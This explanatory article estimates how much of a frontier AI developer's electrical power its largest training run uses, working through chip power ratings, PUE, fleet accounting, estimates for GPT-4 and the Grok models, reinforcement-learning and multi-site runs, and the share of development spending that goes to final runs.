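# How much of a frontier AI developer's power its largest training run uses

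## What is being divided and how it is measured

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, lists five developers as having the most computing capacity in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Each runs a very large number of specialised processors, called AI chips, and all the chips a developer uses at a given time make up its fleet. A training run is one job on some of those chips, usually lasting weeks or months, that produces or improves a model. The question here is how much of the fleet's electrical power the largest training run uses.

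The share of a developer's power that its largest training run uses depends on how it is measured. The same run might account for a quarter of the power in use on a day in the middle of the run, but a sixteenth of the electricity used over the year. Both figures also change if the company leaves out chips it rents, uses the rated capacity of its equipment instead of the power the equipment draws, or counts computing capacity instead of watts.

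### What the chips do

Training a model means repeatedly passing data through it, checking its predictions and adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters). In the pretraining stage, the model learns this way from vast amounts of mostly human-written text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grading procedure scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer's largest run can be either kind.

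Experiments are runs that test a design, a data mixture or a training method, often at small scale, before researchers commit to a large run. Developers also use chips to generate training data and to train models that they never release. The final run comes last and directly produces a released model. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, writes that companies use many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on final runs. Development compute is the computing used for all of this work, including final runs.

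Inference means running a trained model to get output from it. Chatbot replies are the most familiar example, but developers also run models for their own staff and to generate data. RL involves a good deal of inference too, since the model has to produce the attempts that the grader scores. That inference counts as part of the training run because the run cannot proceed without it.

### Rated watts and drawn watts

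Power is a rate, in watts, and energy is power multiplied by time, in watt-hours. A run that draws 250 megawatts (MW) uses 250 megawatt-hours every hour. Working out how much of the fleet a run occupied from its energy total also requires knowing how long it lasted.

Power figures also depend on which equipment is counted. IT power covers the chips, the servers that hold them and the network equipment that connects them. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) defines power usage effectiveness (PUE) as a facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity use of its IT equipment, so it is always above 1. PUE is ordinarily an average over a period such as a year, and Google's was 1.09 in 2025. For sizing a site, Epoch AI uses a peak PUE, the ratio of facility capacity to IT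 capacity, which tends to be a little higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Its defaults are 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

The table shows how quickly the layers add up by applying Epoch AI's factors to 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022.

| Layer | What it adds | Rated watts per chip | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
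| Chip | – | 700 | 70 MW |
| Server | Ordinary processors, memory, fans | 1,275 | 128 MW |
| All IT equipment | Network switches, management machines | about 1,450 | 145 MW |
| Facility, peak PUE 1.2 | Cooling, lighting, electrical losses | about 1,740 | 174 MW |
| Facility, peak PUE 1.4 | The same, at a less efficient site | about 2,030 | 203 MW |

The same chips can be described as a 70 MW cluster or a 203 MW cluster, depending on how much of the equipment around them is counted. For Nvidia's later GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.53 for the server, 1.14 for other IT equipment and 1.4 for the facility. The product is 2.44, so the chips account for about 41% of a site's power at peak. A training run's share of the fleet's power is the same whether it is measured at the chips, the IT equipment or the facility, as long as both figures use the same level and the sites are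 equally efficient. Dividing the run's facility power by the fleet's IT power, at a PUE of 1.4, turns a true share of 25% into 35%.

All the figures in the table are ratings, the most power the equipment should need, and actual draw is lower. Newkirk and colleagues combined measurements of an eight-H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published benchmark data from larger training jobs, and found that even demanding training drew on average no more than 76% of the server's 10.2-kilowatt rating. Epoch AI estimates that whole sites consume 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

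### Two ways to state the share

The engineer's answer is the *peak share*:

peak share = power of the largest run ÷ power of the fleet while the run is under way

The accountant's answer is the *annual energy share*:

annual energy share = energy the largest run uses ÷ energy the fleet uses in a year

Suppose a hypothetical developer has a fleet that draws 1 gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) all year, and its largest training run draws 250 MW for three months. The run's peak share is 250 ÷ 1,000, or 25%. The run uses about 0.55 terawatt-hours and the fleet uses 8.76 over the year, so the run's annual energy share is 6.25%. When the fleet's draw is steady, the annual energy share equals the peak share multiplied by the fraction of the year that the run lasts. Many recent frontier runs have lasted close to 100 days, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the Electric Power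 Research Institute (EPRI) published with Epoch AI. At that length, the annual energy share is a little over a quarter of the peak share.

When the largest run ends, its chips move on to other work, possibly another large run, so a small share of annual energy for that run does not mean that training as a whole uses little.

Real fleets also change in size, and OpenAI's roughly tripled in power during 2025. Suppose the invented fleet grows evenly from 500 MW in January to 1,500 MW in December. It still uses the same energy over the year, so the run's annual energy share is 6.25% whenever the run takes place. But its peak share, measured against the fleet's average power during the run, is 40% in the first quarter and 18% in the last. A peak share without a date is therefore hard to interpret, and dividing the power of a run early in the year by the fleet's year-end power will make the run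 look too small.

The 25% figure also holds only if the run's chips draw the same fraction of their rated power as all the others, and they may not. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in cloud data centres by Patel and colleagues, in which training peaked within about 3% of the rated maximum while inference stayed about 21% below it. Chips in one training job work in step, so their peaks coincide, whereas users' requests arrive at scattered times. If the invented run occupied 250 MW of rated capacity and the remaining 750 MW served users, those percentages would raise its share of the power drawn at peak to 29%, a smaller change than most of the uncertainties that follow.

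### Whose chips count

A developer's fleet is the chips it uses, whoever owns them. Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic run on, so counting only owned chips would leave those two developers with almost no fleet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the most detailed public account of these fleets, therefore counts rented chips, and it reassigns chips when their user changes. For example, in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 chips. From then on, those chips count towards Anthropic's fleet, not that of SpaceXAI, SpaceX's own AI laboratory.

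The same rule excludes chips that a parent company uses for other business. Google rents some chips to outside customers, including Anthropic, and uses others for products such as advertising. Meta uses a large part of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. These chips don't count toward the fleets of Google DeepMind or Meta Superintelligence Labs. Neither parent publishes the split, so the size of each fleet is uncertain. Epoch AI's central guess is that DeepMind used around half of Google's AI computing in 2025, with a plausible range of a third to two-thirds. If that guess is right, measuring a DeepMind run against all of Google's chips would understate its share by about half.

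Microsoft, Amazon and Google also sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models and run them on their own machines. The developer may be unable to switch those chips to research, so it is unclear whether they belong in its fleet. Epoch AI follows each company's accounts. Its estimate for Anthropic includes the chips because Anthropic pays for this computing and books all the revenue, while its estimate for OpenAI probably leaves them out. At the high end, the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models might equal a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Adding a quarter to the hypothetical 1 GW fleet would cut the peak share from 25% to 20%.

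Epoch AI also counts any chip available to the developer as used, even if it is sometimes idle. Its fleet figures therefore measure capacity, and the caution about rated and drawn watts applies to them.

### Estimating power from outside

Few of the quantities in these formulas are public. Vercellino and colleagues note that large cloud companies rarely disclose the loads at their sites because they consider this information commercially sensitive. Developers seldom say exactly which chips they have. Even when satellite images and permits reveal the size of a data centre, who uses it, and how much of it, can remain secret. Outsiders therefore start with information from leaks or filings and convert it into the quantities they need, and each starting point introduces its own error.

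Spending is often the easiest figure to find. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2024 was equivalent to roughly 209,000 H100s by dividing a spending rate of about $3.6 billion a year by a price of $1.95 per chip-hour and the 8,760 hours in a year. The weak point is the price. Epoch AI thought anything from $1.50 to $2.50 was plausible, and that range alone moves the estimate from about 270,000 down to about 160,000. Prices also differ between developers. Google DeepMind mostly uses chips that Google designs, with no outside cloud company taking a profit, and Epoch AI puts its cost below $1 for the same computing capacity. A dollar of its spending therefore corresponds to about twice as many watts as a dollar of Anthropic's, or more.

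The measures can differ widely, as a comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI shows. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but at the end of that year it had about three-quarters as much power and, on Epoch AI's central estimates, about 68% as much computing capacity. Timing may explain part of the gap, since spending covers a year and power a single date, and Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year. Cheaper chips and different accounting may also contribute. Anthropic's power figure comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, so it may be unreliable.

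Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run, don't depend on price. They became the usual way to state the size of a training job because cloud companies bill for training in this unit. To estimate energy, analysts commonly multiply chip-hours by the manufacturer's power rating and then by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data center's total energy use to that of its computing equipment. Newkirk and colleagues tested methods based on rated power against measured training jobs and found errors of 27–37%, compared with about 11% for a model fitted to measurements. The energy used per chip-hour also varies by chip. Including each chip's share of the server's power, Nvidia's older A100 is rated at about 810 watts and the recent GB300 at about 1,940.

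A count of arithmetic operations is an even less direct measure of electricity use. For a language model, it can be calculated from the model's design. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives roughly six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model trains on, plus a term that grows with the length of the text. Dividing the total by the speed the chips achieve during the run gives chip-hours, but data sheets don't list that speed. Utilisation, the achieved fraction of rated speed, is typically 30–40% in large training runs, according to EPRI. Rated speed depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers, and roughly doubles when a run moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

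Ostrovsky puts recent frontier training runs on the order of 10²⁶ operations. On H100s, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 35 million chip-hours with 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, or about 94 million with 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation. At rated IT power, the run would use 51 gigawatt-hours in the first case and 136 in the second.

When a chip does less work, its power draw does not fall in proportion. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on growing numbers of H100s. Between 128 and 2,048 chips, the work done per chip fell by 37%, because the chips spent more time waiting for data from one another. Power per chip fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 watts, so each operation used about 50% more energy on the larger cluster. The test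 used a small model and a simple way of dividing the work, and a developer would tune a real run much better, so the 37% is not a reliable estimate for frontier training. But because power per chip stayed nearly constant, the number of chips in a run is a better guide to its power than the number of operations it completes.

Watts are the closest of these measures to the quantity in question, but they are a poor guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), calculated by dividing a chip's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 H100e. The unit measures what chips could do at full speed, regardless of how fully they are used. Sites can rank differently by H100e than by watts. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has 1,037 MW of IT power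 and 818,000 H100e. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has less power (946 MW) but more capacity (1,112,000 H100e) because its chips do more computation per watt.

A run with newer chips than the rest of the fleet uses a larger share of the developer's computing capacity than of its power. If the hypothetical developer's 250 MW run used GB200s and the other 750 MW powered H100s, the run would use 25% of the power and 37% of the computing capacity.

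## How much power the largest run draws

Outsiders usually estimate a run's power by counting its chips and doing one multiplication:

power of the run = number of chips × watts per chip, with shared equipment

An H100 draws 700 watts on its own. The server and other shared equipment roughly double that, to about 1,450 watts by Epoch AI's factors or about 1,500 by EPRI's. A run on 100,000 H100s therefore needs 145–150 MW.

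A run's power draw also depends on the type of chip. By Epoch AI's figures, a GB200 needs about 2,090 watts of IT power and its successor, the GB300, about 2,220. Amazon's Trainium2, which Anthropic uses in large numbers, needs about 871. A training run reported to use 100,000 chips could therefore draw anywhere from 87 to 222 MW of IT power.

### Testing the method on past runs

The table applies the multiplication to four models for which there is some public evidence about the chips. Grok is the model family of xAI, which became SpaceXAI.

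| Model | Chips | Rated IT power |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (released 2023) | about 25,000 A100s | 23 MW |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 100,000 H100s | 145 MW |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 100,000 to 200,000 H100s | 145–290 MW |
| Grok 5 (in training in 2026) | 110,000 to 220,000 GB200s and GB300s | 240–490 MW |

The chip count for GPT-4 comes from leaked data, which suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. EPRI gives 22 MW for the cluster, almost the same as the figure in the table. The two figures probably rest on the same chip count, so their agreement is better evidence for the watts per chip than for the count.

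Grok 3's power draw is easier to check because a power company also had to plan for the site. xAI trained the model at Colossus 1 in Memphis, which then held about 100,000 H100s. Fortune (2024) reported that officials at the local utility expected the site to draw up to 150 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.2, 100,000 H100s would need 174 MW at their full rating, or about 130 MW if they averaged three-quarters of it. The utility's figure falls between the two. EPRI also uses 150 MW, which means Grok 3's run drew about seven times as much power as GPT-4's.

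But that figure is for the whole site, and the run may have been smaller. EPRI thinks xAI may have trained Grok 3 for around 120 days. If all 100,000 chips had worked on it throughout, the run would have taken 288 million chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI trained on a larger scale, took only 246 million, so the Grok 3 run may have used fewer chips on average than the site contained. Glenn Lockwood's notes on Colossus mention a rumour that its four halls of 25,000 chips were not designed to run as a single system. A run in three of the halls would have needed 109 MW.

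The other possibility is that the Grok 4 estimate is too low. Epoch AI also estimates that training the model took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Doing that many in 246 million H100-hours would require each chip to average 57% of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, well above the usual 30–40%. At 40%, the run would have needed about 350 million chip-hours. The two estimates are consistent if xAI used 8-bit arithmetic for most of the work. Epoch AI warns of significant uncertainty because xAI's public statements about its training are often vague.

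Epoch AI's energy estimate for Grok 4 starts from the 246 million H100-hours and multiplies by:

- 700 watts for the chip
- 2.03 for the other hardware
- 1.2 for the facility
- about three-quarters, because average draw is below peak draw

The result is about 310 gigawatt-hours, but the average power depends on how many chips xAI used. The run would have lasted 102 days at about 128 MW on 100,000 chips, or 51 days at 256 MW on 200,000. EPRI could not establish how many chips were online at the time. The Chinese news report *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段* (IT之家, 2026) says that xAI used the cluster of about 200,000 chips for both RL and other training. Epoch AI lists the enlarged Colossus's power capacity as 280 MW, so at the upper end of the table's range for Grok 4, one run would have used essentially all of the site's capacity.

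### The largest runs of 2026

Grok 5 is the only very large run of 2026 for which both the site and the chips there are publicly known. It was still unreleased on 7 December. In its May IPO filing, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), SpaceX described Grok 5 as "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II", the company's second Memphis data centre.

The same filing lists the chips at Colossus 2, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses satellite images to estimate when each group came online. The first cluster, with about 110,000 GB200s and 210 MW of "compute power", was ready by October 2025. The second, with 110,000 GB300s and 220 MW, was ready by April 2026. By mid-June SpaceX had added a third, with at least 220,000 GB300s and over 400 MW. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the servers alone. Including the remaining IT equipment, it estimates the site's total at 239 MW after the first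 cluster, 490 MW after the second and 946 MW after the third.

SpaceX has not said how much of this power Grok 5 uses, but it is unlikely to be all of it. On 8 April Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). He did not say which would become Grok 5. An equal split of the 490 MW then available would have given each model 70 MW. A run that filled one of the two clusters would have needed 240–250 MW. A run that filled both would have left nothing for the other six models, so 490 MW is an upper limit for that spring. From June a single run could have drawn more, although SpaceX was also renting part of the site to other companies.

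R&D World repeats a rumour that Grok 5 is training on more than 200,000 chips that draw about 1 GW. That would be nearly 5,000 watts per chip, more than twice what a GB200 or GB300 needs, including its associated IT equipment. Even with cooling and power losses at a peak PUE of 1.4, the 220,000 chips in the first two clusters would draw less than 700 MW. The rumour probably combines the chip count for one part of the site with the planned power for the whole site.

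Past growth in power and computing provides another rough check. EPRI started from about 100 MW for the largest runs in early 2025 and projected growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, which implies 330–490 MW by the middle of 2026, including cooling. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Running five times Grok 4's estimated chip-hours on GB200s in 100 days would take roughly 200,000 chips and 420 MW of IT power. Both methods assume that the trend continued, so they cannot confirm that any developer made such a run. Based on these estimates and the Colossus 2 clusters, a reasonable guess for the largest run of 2026 is about 250–500 MW.

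The largest run may well have been at a company other than xAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed how many chips they used to train their newest models, how long the runs lasted or how much power they drew. Epoch AI notes that the developers of several large models reveal too little for a direct estimate even of the number of operations. Epoch's description of Grok 4 as the largest known run was still online in July 2026, but it is partly a result of xAI disclosing more than its competitors.

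Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or roughly 610 MW, at the end of 2025. A training run confined to that campus could not have drawn more power than that, but it is unknown how much any run used.

The missing figures also can't be inferred from how new or capable a model is. OpenAI's final run for GPT-5 used less computing than the one for GPT-4.5, its predecessor, according to Epoch AI, which expected the next flagship to use more than either. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training computing, and EPRI estimates that its training drew only around 3 MW.

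### How reinforcement learning runs draw power

In pretraining, all the chips do much the same work at the same time. A large RL run usually divides its chips into two groups. The generators run the current version of the model to attempt tasks, often many times each. The trainers use the scored attempts to adjust the model's parameters, then send the new version to the generators, and the cycle repeats.

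Generation makes poor use of a chip's arithmetic speed. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip must read the model's parameters from memory, which can take longer than the calculation. Processing many attempts together helps, but some attempts are much longer than others, so chips can sit idle until the last ones finish.

How low utilisation falls is uncertain. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for pretraining. For RL, they assume 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. Using the geometric mean of each range, an RL operation takes 2.3 times as many chip-hours as a pretraining operation with the main-text figures, and about 7 times as many with the appendix figures. These ranges are assumptions, not measurements, and the gap between the two RL ranges is a good reason to distrust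 any estimate of an RL run's energy that starts from a count of operations.

Power falls much less than utilisation between pretraining and RL. Suppose three-quarters of the chips in an RL run are generating and the rest are training. If the generating chips peak 21% below their rated power and the training chips 3% below, as in the cloud measurements by Patel and colleagues, the run peaks at about 84% of its rating, compared with 97% for a pretraining run on the same chips. The number of chips is therefore still a good guide to an RL run's power, provided the count includes the chips used for generation.

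The generators are easy to miss because they need not be near the trainers. Take a model with 1 trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, so that a full copy is 2 terabytes. If two sites pretrain it together and exchange corrections of that size every ten seconds, the link between them must carry about 1.6 terabits per second. A remote group of RL generators that receives a new copy every ten minutes needs about 27 gigabits per second, one-sixtieth as much, and the attempts it sends back are mostly text. (The intervals are invented, and engineers can compress both kinds of traffic.)

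Older chips can also do this work if a group of them has enough memory to hold the model. They produce fewer attempts per watt, but they don't have to delay the trainers if the method can use attempts from a slightly outdated version of the model. EPRI notes that the hardware for this kind of training may differ from pretraining clusters, which could make the training easier to spread across several sites.

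All this makes it harder to say where one run ends. Leaving out the chips that generate attempts during RL can change which job counts as a developer's largest run, as well as how large that run appears. A slide at Grok 4's launch suggested, somewhat ambiguously, that xAI had used as much computing for RL as for pretraining. Suppose, hypothetically, that the RL stage used 200,000 H100s and that three-quarters of them generated attempts. The stage would then have needed 290 MW, twice as much as Grok 3's pretraining. Without the chips generating attempts, it would have needed only about 73 MW, half as much as Grok 3's pretraining.

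The generators and the second model that grades their attempts during the run both belong in the count, because the run cannot proceed without them. This reasoning does not cover attempts that the developer generated months earlier and stored, because the chips that generated them are free for other work during the run. In practice, a developer may move chips between generating attempts and serving users from hour to hour, and an outsider who sees only the site's power cannot tell the two uses apart.

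### Runs spread over several sites

Pretraining can also extend beyond one site, as documented for Google's Gemini models. The Gemini 1.5 technical report, which EPRI cites, describes training on several groups of 4,096 TPUv4 chips "distributed across multiple datacenters". Jeff Dean, a leader of the Gemini project, later said the data centres were in more than one metropolitan area. Google has not said how far apart they were. It has reportedly also built training clusters whose sites are 15 to 50 miles apart.

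In the simplest arrangement, each site trains a full copy of the model on different data. The sites then combine their corrections to the model so that all the copies stay the same. A signal crosses 50 miles of optical fibre in less than a thousandth of a second, and EPRI considers the delays low enough, in principle, for sites thousands of miles apart. But longer delays reduce efficiency, and the developer has to install or rent enough fibre to carry the data.

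SpaceX's experience suggests that connecting data centres can be difficult even within one city. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that delays and mismatched chips hampered the company's attempts to connect Colossus 1 with its other data centres. Colossus 1 had a mixture of chips. In a post reproduced in TweakTown's *Elon Musk*, Musk counted 230,000, including 30,000 GB200s. When chips of different speeds share a pretraining run, the faster ones have to wait unless engineers give them more of the work. These problems make it more likely that Grok 5's pretraining stayed at Colossus 2, the only site that SpaceX's filing names for it.

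The power of a run over several sites is the sum of what its chips use at each one. If a 300 MW run is split evenly across three campuses, the utility at each campus supplies only 100 MW of it. A developer's largest run can therefore use more power than its largest site can supply. This matters most for Google, which has shown that it can train across sites. Even for Gemini 1.5, the public description gives the size of each group of chips but not the number of groups, so it is not enough to calculate the run's power.

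## Experiments, data generation and unreleased models

The final training run of a released model takes a small part of the compute used to develop it. At the three companies with usable public figures, final runs accounted for roughly 10% to 23% of spending on development compute. The rest went to trial runs, failed runs, generating training data and unreleased models. These estimates are rough, but measurements from a smaller developer that publishes its records also show final runs taking a small share.

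### What happens before a final run

Training at full size costs too much for trial and error, so researchers start with small trials, which engineers often call derisking runs. They commonly train several small models of increasing size and extrapolate from the results to a large one. Each trial uses little energy, but a developer runs many of them. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports 813 development runs for a series of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Those runs used 459 megawatt-hours in total, an average of a little over half a megawatt-hour each. The final run of the largest model in the series, with 13 billion parameters, used 230 megawatt-hours, about as much as 400 average trials.

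Some runs fail, for example because training becomes unstable or a new batch of data makes the model worse. A failed run uses power like any other until someone stops it. Published accounts count failures together with other experiments, so how much power failed runs use on their own is unknown.

Much of the data for later stages of training now comes from other models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) describes how the Allen Institute used models to generate training examples for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The institute also used a model to screen problems for RL, discarding those the model solved too often to learn much from. This work ran on Frontier, a supercomputer with AMD chips, while the training ran on Nvidia H100s in Texas.

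Some models never reach the public. Six of the 13 fully trained models that Morrison, Na and colleagues list were for internal experiments, though they used only 84 of the 913 megawatt-hours used by all 13. A frontier developer may shelve a much larger model. Meta reportedly discussed abandoning Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 family, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If a developer drops its largest model after training it, an estimate of final runs will miss the developer's largest run, because that run did not produce a released model.

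OpenAI's research consists of about 300 projects. In Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, describes ranking all of them every one to two months to decide which get computing power. He says more of it goes to exploration than to "training the actual artifact", though he doesn't say how much more. He had a reason to stress this because he was presenting OpenAI as more exploratory than its rivals, but he also helps decide how the chips are used.

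### A developer that measured everything

Olmo 3 has the most complete public record. Morrison, Smith and Strubell logged the chips' power several times a second and added the overhead for servers and cooling. They report the carbon emissions from each kind of work. Dividing these by their assumed emissions per kilowatt-hour gives the electricity used.

| Work on Olmo 3 | Chip-hours | Electricity |
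|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 1.49 million (H100) | 1.95 GWh |
| Experiments, failed runs and other trials | 6.85 million (H100) | 8.30 GWh |
| Data generation | 4.87 million (AMD) | 2.03 GWh |
| Total | – | 12.28 GWh |

Final runs used 16% of the electricity, slightly less than data generation did. The largest run was the pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter model, which used 1.42 gigawatt-hours (GWh), about 12% of the total.

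Trials took 68.5% of the chip-hours in pretraining, where the final runs were large compared with the experiments before them. They took 97.5% in mid-training, a later stage on more carefully selected data, because researchers compared many data mixtures. In RL they took 91–93%. Each added stage has its own settings to test, and Olmo 3 had at least six cycles of testing, compared with one for a model with only pretraining.

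The institute's earlier models needed far less experimentation. In the 2025 measurements by Morrison and colleagues, development runs used 459 megawatt-hours and the fully trained models 913, so development took a third of the total. The 2026 paper gives the earlier figure as about 50% of the total, but the 2025 paper's abstract gives it as about 50% of the energy used for training. On the same basis, without data generation, the share for Olmo 3 was 81%, so the rise was steeper than the 2026 paper suggests. Counting the six internal models as development would raise the earlier share to 40%.

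These models are small by frontier standards. Grok 4's training took an estimated 246 million H100-hours, more than 200 times as many as the largest Olmo 3 run. A frontier developer might experiment proportionately less because its final runs are so big, or proportionately more because it has fewer published results to build on. The Olmo record isn't enough to determine which, and the evidence on frontier developers is financial.

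### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on development compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. Only about $0.5 billion of the $5 billion went to final training runs. OpenAI owned hardly any AI chips at the time, so its cloud bills cover nearly all the chips it used.

The totals come from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for "amortized" research computing, meaning that OpenAI spread the cost over several years' accounts. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the $1 billion to estimate 2024 spending. It then added training and research together, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates the two.

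Epoch AI estimated the cost of final runs separately, model by model. It looked at models that OpenAI released or announced from about the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. For GPT-4.5, which makes up most of the total, it multiplied the likely number of chips by the length of the run and the price of a chip-hour. For the others it started from the number of operations, often with very wide ranges, such as 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ for Sora Turbo, a video model. For the o-series, OpenAI's first reasoning models, it assumed that the extra training took 1% to 30% as much computing as training the models they started from.

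Several inputs are weak. The investor documents are from September 2024, so their last-quarter figures are projections. The two-year schedule is a guess, and doubling the charge assumes that none of the charge came from research in earlier years. If OpenAI spent only $1 billion on research computing in 2024, development compute falls to $4 billion and final runs' share of it rises from 9.6% to 12%. If it spent $3 billion, the share falls to 8%.

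None of this undermines the main result, because final runs would have to have cost $2.5 billion, about five times the estimate, to make up half of development compute. A total computing bill of $6–7 billion is also plausible, given that OpenAI had revenue of around $3.7 billion in 2024 and lost a great deal of money.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

In January 2026 two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Their listing documents state what they spent on computing for research and development. Both companies publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the models' final training runs and repeat the comparison.

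| Company | Development compute | Spending period | Models released | Share of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | Q2 2024 to Q1 2025 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | Q3 2024 to Q2 2025 | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | 12.3% |

The release periods start one quarter after the spending periods because a company pays for a model's development before releasing it. The right lag is uncertain, and it matters when spending grows fast. If spending triples every year and the true lag is two quarters, the models should be compared with earlier, lower spending, and a share of 10% becomes about 13%.

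Denain and Wu converted operations into chip-hours and multiplied by a price per chip-hour to get a cost in dollars. They did not know the utilisation or the price, so they drew both at random 50,000 times. Most of the prices drawn fell between $1.50 and $3.00. Across that range and their 15–35% range for pretraining utilisation, the cost of a run varies by a factor of 4.7. Each draw applied one price to all of a company's models and treated utilisation the same way, because they judged that both depend more on the market and the period than on the model. Errors therefore don't average out across models, and the error bars are wide.

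MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. MiniMax has not disclosed enough to determine the model's training compute, so Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They consider this reasonable partly because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. Without the Hailuo family, the final runs' share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is a lower bound, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves any experiments for Hailuo in the total. If Hailuo 02 cost $51 million and the other runs cost their median estimates, the share would be about 48%, which makes MiniMax the only one of the three companies where final runs could plausibly have accounted for close to half of the total.

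The spending totals in the table may be too low, which would make the shares too high. Z.ai's total covers fees to outside computing providers but omits hardware that the company owns, so the true share of final runs is probably a little below 12.3%. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI gives MiniMax $142 million of development compute for the first three quarters of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu give for those quarters plus the one before. For Z.ai, it gives $183 million for the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million of Denain and Wu's total for the previous half-year. Different categories or exchange rates may explain the mismatch.

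By Epoch AI's figures, serving users (inference) took only about a fifth of MiniMax's computing bill and a twentieth of Z.ai's. Final training runs therefore made up about 18% of all computing at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, compared with 7% at OpenAI in 2024.

### From dollars to watts

Spending is a reasonable guide to chip-hours when a company rents similar chips at similar prices, because the company pays for a chip whether or not it is busy. Spending is a poorer guide to operations because, as Denain and Wu point out, failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs keep chips less busy during experiments than during final runs. If experiments had half the utilisation of final runs, final runs with 10% of the chip-hours would account for 18% of the operations.

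The effect on power is much smaller. In the work on Olmo 3, excluding data generation, development took 82.2% of the chip-hours and 80.9% of the chips' energy, so a chip on development work drew about 8% less power, on average, than a chip on a final run. The same difference at OpenAI would raise the share of final runs from 9.6% to a little over 10%.

Long idle periods would matter more. In the Olmo 3 records, the chips that updated the model during RL spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for new attempts and averaged 130–220 watts, against about 600 for the chips generating the attempts. Suppose OpenAI's experimental chips stood idle 30% of the time at 175 watts and otherwise drew 600, while the chips on its final runs drew 600 throughout. Even on this pessimistic assumption, final runs would account for about 12% of the energy, close to their share in dollars.

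The period matters much more, because these shares cover a year's spending and so resemble shares of annual energy use, not of peak power. If the fleet stayed the same size all year, a run that used 10% of the year's development compute in 100 days would occupy about 36% of the development chips during those days. A single run could therefore use a large share of a developer's research chips for months, even though final runs are a small part of development over the year.

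The evidence is also getting old. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI spent on computing in all of 2024. No public source splits that sum between final runs and other development. At OpenAI, the final run's share of development computing may have fallen in 2025. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total development, including experiments, probably took more computing.

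### Do followers need fewer experiments?

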